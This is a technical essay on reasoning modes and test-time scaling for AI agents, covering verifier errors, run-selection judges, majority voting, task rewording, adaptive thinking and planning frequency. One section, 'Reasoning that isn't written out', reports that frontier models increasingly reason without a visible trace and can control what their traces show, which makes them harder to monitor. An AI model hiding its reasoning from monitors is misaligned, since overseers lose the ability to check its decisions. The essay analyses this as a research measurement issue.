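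Nearly all the agents in the 2026 benchmarks reason before they act, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Thinkingbox agents ran at medium reasoning effort, and the CausalDS agents ran at high effort where the model allowed it. One exception, Mistral Large 3, ran on Thinkingbox without reasoning. It solved 4.7% of the tasks on one attempt and 25.4% at least once in 20, but it differs from the other models in much more than its reasoning setting. A proper test would run one current model 20 times per task with reasoning and 20 times without it, then compare both pass@k and pass^k.

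### Reasoning that isn't written out

Even that test would now measure something different than it would have a few years ago. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Switching off the trace in such a model doesn't remove all of its reasoning, so a small gap between thinking and direct mode could mean that the model reasoned internally rather than that the task needed no reasoning.

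Internal reasoning could also weaken the link between reasoning and variety. A written trace makes an agent's decisions vary more between attempts because the software samples its tokens at random. The model's computation before each token involves no random sampling. A model that reasons internally could therefore, in principle, become more accurate on one attempt without this added variation, but it would also lose some of the coverage that different traces provide.

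The institute also found that models can better control what appears in their reasoning when asked to. Inserting a fixed trace and resampling the action still measures how much the action varies after that text. But such an experiment reveals less about how the model reached its decision as more of the reasoning happens outside the trace.

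## Tests of choosing among attempts and of reasoning only when needed

Thinking mode's advantage when given eight attempts is useful only if something can identify a successful attempt, failed attempts do no lasting harm, and the gain justifies running the extra attempts. Coding tasks often meet these conditions. Software can run eight versions of a function in isolated copies of a computer, test each one and delete the failures. Sending a payment is different because eight attempts could send the money eight times. Running the attempts on eight copies of the phone wouldn't help, because every copy would use the same bank account.

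### What a mistaken verifier costs

Suppose a verifier checks attempts one at a time, and the agent stops at the first one it accepts. The verifier wrongly rejects a share r of correct attempts and wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect ones. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that an accepted attempt is correct is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so retrying can't raise the result.

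In the earlier worked example, thinking mode has p = 0.20 on a hard step. If the verifier's error rates are both 10%, each attempt has an 18% chance of being correct and accepted, and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted. The verifier accepts an attempt within eight tries 91% of the time, and 69% of the attempts it accepts are correct, so the agent succeeds 63% of the time. It would succeed 20% of the time with one attempt and 83% with eight attempts and a perfect verifier, so the imperfect verifier preserves about two-thirds of the gain from retrying.

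False acceptances lower success more than false rejections do, because a false acceptance ends the search, whereas the agent can try again after a false rejection. Success would be 80% with only the false rejections and 66% with only the false acceptances.

The table shows the same calculation for the whole example, in which 70% of steps are easy and 30% are hard. The last two rows also include 10% false rejections.

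| | Direct mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Eight attempts, perfect verifier | 80.1% | 95.0% |
| Eight attempts, 10% false acceptances | 76.4% | 87.6% |
| Eight attempts, 30% false acceptances | 72.7% | 78.8% |

A bad verifier hurts thinking mode more than non-thinking mode because thinking mode's advantage comes from hard steps, where most attempts are wrong. That advantage disappears once the verifier accepts about two-thirds of wrong attempts.

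### Unit tests as verifiers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured false acceptances on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs worked. In one task, which was to return only the positive numbers from a list, a faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

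Weaker models wrote more of these faulty programs that passed. For some models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have raised those models to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts, because later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where passing programs were more likely to be wrong. If the harm from accepting a wrong program is four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this part of the study, even with free computing. On the hard step above, accepted attempts are correct 2.25 times as often as they are wrong, so trying at all is worthwhile only if the harm from a false acceptance is less than 2.25 times the benefit of a success.

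The models in this study are old, and newer ones presumably write fewer faulty programs, but the limit still applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

### A judge that compares whole runs

Most tasks on a phone or desktop have no unit tests, so another model usually has to act as the verifier. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran Agent S3 ten times on each OSWorld task, in separate virtual machines. A model compared the screenshots before and after each action and wrote down what had changed. A judge model then compared the summaries of all ten runs, along with each run's first and last screenshots, and picked one run.

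The average GPT-5 run succeeded 62.6% of the time, and the chosen run 69.9%. For the weaker GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 49.8% and 60.2%. When another judge scored each GPT-5 Mini run separately, the runs it chose succeeded only 50.4% of the time, so comparing the runs with each other seems to help.

On 159 of the 361 tasks, some of the GPT-5 runs succeeded and others failed. The judge picked a successful run on 78.4% of these tasks. The reported rates imply that a random pick would have been right on about 62% of them, and that a perfect judge would have raised overall success to about 79%. The judge therefore achieved a little over two-fifths of the possible gain over random picking. A manual review raised its accuracy to 92.8%, because OSWorld's automatic check rejects some valid solutions. But the reviewers looked only at picks that the check had marked wrong, so their review could not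 lower the figure.

Higher coverage didn't always lead to more success. With four runs of Claude Opus 4.5, at least one run succeeded on 74.5% of tasks, and the run the judge chose succeeded on 69.9%. With one run from each of four models, coverage rose to 80.5%, but the chosen run's success rate fell to 68.4%. The mixture included GPT-5 Mini, so the judge probably had more failures to reject. A mode that raises pass@8 and lowers pass@1 also gives the judge more failures to reject.

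On AndroidWorld, choosing among three runs raised success from 68.1% to 71.6%, a difference of about four tasks that could be chance. Nearly all the cost comes from running the agent. A GPT-5 run on OSWorld cost $0.72 and took 15 minutes on average, while judging ten runs cost $0.03. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that separate virtual machines don't isolate runs that share an email account or a shopping cart.

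### Majority voting

Voting means sampling several answers and returning the most common one, so it needs no verifier. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as self-consistency, for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

As the number of votes grows, the result settles on the answer the model gives most often. Voting can therefore make a usually correct answer more reliable, but it discards a correct answer that appears less often than some wrong one. If every step in the worked example offers just two plausible decisions and the agent takes a vote among nine attempts, thinking mode's success on easy steps rises from 85% to 99%. On hard steps it falls from 20% to 2%, although at least one of the nine attempts is correct 87% of the time. Both modes end up at about 70% overall, because voting removes thinking mode's loss on the easy steps and its gain on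 the hard ones.

A correct answer with 20% of the votes can still win if the wrong answers are scattered widely enough. Weighting the votes can also help. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off each reasoning trace three-quarters of the way through, had the model finish it again, and gave more weight to answers the model reached again. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answer 66% of the time when it was correct and 22% of the time when it was wrong. By their theorem for questions with two possible answers, rates like these let the correct answer win with about 25% of the original votes instead of 50%, though 20% would still be too few.

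An agent can vote among several possible next actions and carry out only the winner, so it doesn't need copies of the device. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), voting among ten candidate actions at each step raised a web agent's success from 38.8% to 43.2%. With twenty candidates, success fell by 0.2 points.

### Choosing each action before carrying it out

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the vote with a second model. At each turn, the agent proposed four or eight actions, and this selector model picked the one that seemed most likely to make progress. It could therefore pick a good action even if most of the candidates were bad. If the task were to make a payment, the agent would send only one of the proposed transfers, though the selector could still pick the wrong one.

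On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on a single run rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and to 55.2% with eight. The rate for the larger K2-Horizon-375B rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and to 76.7% with eight. Coverage and the share of tasks that the agents solved in all four runs also rose. The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selectors tended to reject repeats of a failed command.

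However, the method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens, and both selectors were stronger than the agents they guided. Kimi-K3, one of the selectors, solves about 88% of these tasks by itself, so anyone who can afford to call it at every turn could use it as the agent instead. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test a selector weaker than the agent, so it's unclear how well an agent could choose among its own proposals.

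The paper also proves that selection can't lower expected reward if, averaged over the states the agent reaches, the chosen actions are at least as good as its ordinary ones. Some steps may get worse if others improve enough to compensate.

### Variety from the wording of the task

Like reasoning, rewording a task can make attempts differ. *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance* (Dalal, Segal and colleagues, 2025) introduces Variator, a program that rewrites a task k times and attempts each version once. For example, a puzzle about tiling a royal causeway might become one about painting a spaceship that requires the same calculation.

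Their theorem assumes that rewording shifts the success chance by a random amount between −w and w, with results below 0 or above 1 set to 0 or 1. If the original chance is 0, half of the versions stay at 0 and the others average w/2, so the overall average is w/4. Whatever the original chance, it follows that

pass@k ≥ 1 − (1 − w/4)^k

With w = 0.2, ten attempts succeed at least 40% of the time, even on a task that the model never solves in its original wording. But this bound depends heavily on the assumption that rewording a task can raise the model's success rate, so it fails for tasks the model can't solve in any wording.

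Dalal and colleagues compared Variator with plain repetition on 60 competition programming problems, using two reasoning models:

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repetition | 29.8% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Variator | 26.5% | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| o3-mini, repetition | 57.1% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| o3-mini, Variator | 55.3% | 74.5% | 76.6% |

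Variator did worse than the other method with one attempt and slightly better with ten or more, although both used the same model in the same reasoning mode. The phone agents showed a similar reversal, but Variator's gains are under one point and could be noise. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the original problems, which would put the reworded versions at a disadvantage.

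They therefore repeated the test, replacing each original with a reworded version. Variator's lead at 20 attempts grew to 5.4 points for Claude and 2.0 for o3-mini. This probably overstates the benefit, because they put each estimated success chance p straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives too low a result when the estimate is noisy. The estimate for plain repetition came from only 20 solutions per problem, while Variator's drew on 24 different versions. If the true p is 0.05, for example, pass@20 is 64%, but an estimate from 20 solutions averages 48%.

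Both models reasoned before answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewording the task would raise direct mode's coverage as much as reasoning does. Dalal and colleagues also expect rewording to help less when task descriptions are short, and "Search for hotels in London" has few words to change.

### Training a model to choose when to think

The other remedy is to reason only where it helps. Ideally, an agent would keep the phone agents' gains on unstable steps and avoid their losses on stable ones. None of the experiments below shows an agent doing this. AdaptThink comes closest, but it was tested on mathematics problems.

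Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, used reinforcement learning to teach DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models to choose between thinking and direct mode. Each response is scored as

R − R_ref + δ if the model answers directly, and R − R_ref if it thinks first

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_ref is the original model's average score on that problem. The bonus δ was 0.05. Training therefore favours a direct answer when it costs less than five percentage points of accuracy, compared with both thinking and the original model. The original model always thinks, so by itself it would never discover the bonus. Zhang and colleagues made it answer directly in half of the training responses.

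The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems, from easiest to hardest.

| | GSM-8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, thinking mode | 87.9% | 90.2% | 53.5% |
| Original model, direct mode | 85.1% | 80.6% | 24.2% |
| After AdaptThink | 91.0% | 92.0% | 55.6% |
| Share answered directly after AdaptThink | 99.6% | 76.6% | 6.3% |

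The trained model scored higher than the original model in either mode on all three sets, and its responses were 40% shorter on average. But choosing the right mode can't explain all of the improvement. On GSM-8K the trained model answered almost everything directly and still scored six points higher than the original model in direct mode, so the training must have improved the direct answers.

Thinking mode was also more accurate on all three sets before the training, so the training had little harm from reasoning to remove. Zhang and colleagues report average accuracy but not pass@k, so their results don't show whether the training made the model lose some of its rare successes.

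### Planning at some steps

An agent can also follow one plan for several steps. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied how often Llama-3.3-70B wrote a new plan in two games: Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and a search through a partly hidden network. In both games, the model did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned at every step or never.

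The agent that planned at every step also retraced its path most often in the network game. If each new plan is a fresh sample, one may send the agent left and the next may send it back. Paglieri and colleagues count this instability as a cost of planning, along with tokens and delay. In their framework, a new plan is worthwhile only if

E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)] > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

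where V again stands for expected future reward.

Asking the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It first learned from games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded progress in Crafter and penalized the tokens used in each plan. The resulting agent did better than one with the same training but no plans. But without the example games, the agent that could choose when to plan did worse than the one that never planned.

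After both stages, the small model scored 0.387 in Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the untrained larger one, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. These scores are averages over whole games, so they don't show whether the agent planned only at the difficult moments.

### Stopping to think in a live game

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) used a fast model's confidence to decide when to reason in the shooting game Doom. The fast model picks from a list of commands, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and gives each a probability. When the highest probability is low, a slower reasoning model takes over.

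On 600 recorded decisions, a fast model called Laya agreed with a rule-based expert 56% of the time, and the reasoning model, Qwen3.6-35B, agreed 69% of the time. When Laya handed the 30% of decisions it was least confident about to the reasoning model, overall agreement rose to 75%. Handing over a random 30% would have given about 60%.

The combination's lead over the reasoning model alone is uncertain. Bailo also used half of the games to choose the fast model and the share of decisions to pass on, then tested the choice on the other half. The combination still beat random selection by 13 points, but its lead over the better of the two models was only 5 points, with an interval from −12 to +11. When the fast models saw the commands in random order, the combination scored 5 points below the reasoning model.

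An accurate model's confidence didn't necessarily show when it needed help. Kev 9B was slightly more accurate than Laya, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so handing off its least confident decisions worked no better than handing off random ones. Laya's confidence was useful because it was high in fights, which Laya handled well, and low when Laya should have headed for the exit.

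A phone agent could sample several direct actions and reason only when they differ. It would then skip reasoning on most stable steps. But an agent that presses Enter every time on the hotel screen would never reason there, even though reasoning can add the most coverage at such steps.

In live play, the game continued while the reasoning model worked, so in the versions that let its plans run to completion, a plan typically took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the screen it was based on. No version reached the exit in any of the 33 games. When told that some doors need keys, the reasoning model often took ordinary closed doors for locked ones. A fixed rule that chose "explore" whenever the switch triggered covered as much of the map as the best reasoning version. The agent died about twice as often with the rule, but with three games per version, the difference could be chance. The recorded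 test could not have predicted how useful exploring would be, because the expert never counted "explore" as the correct command.
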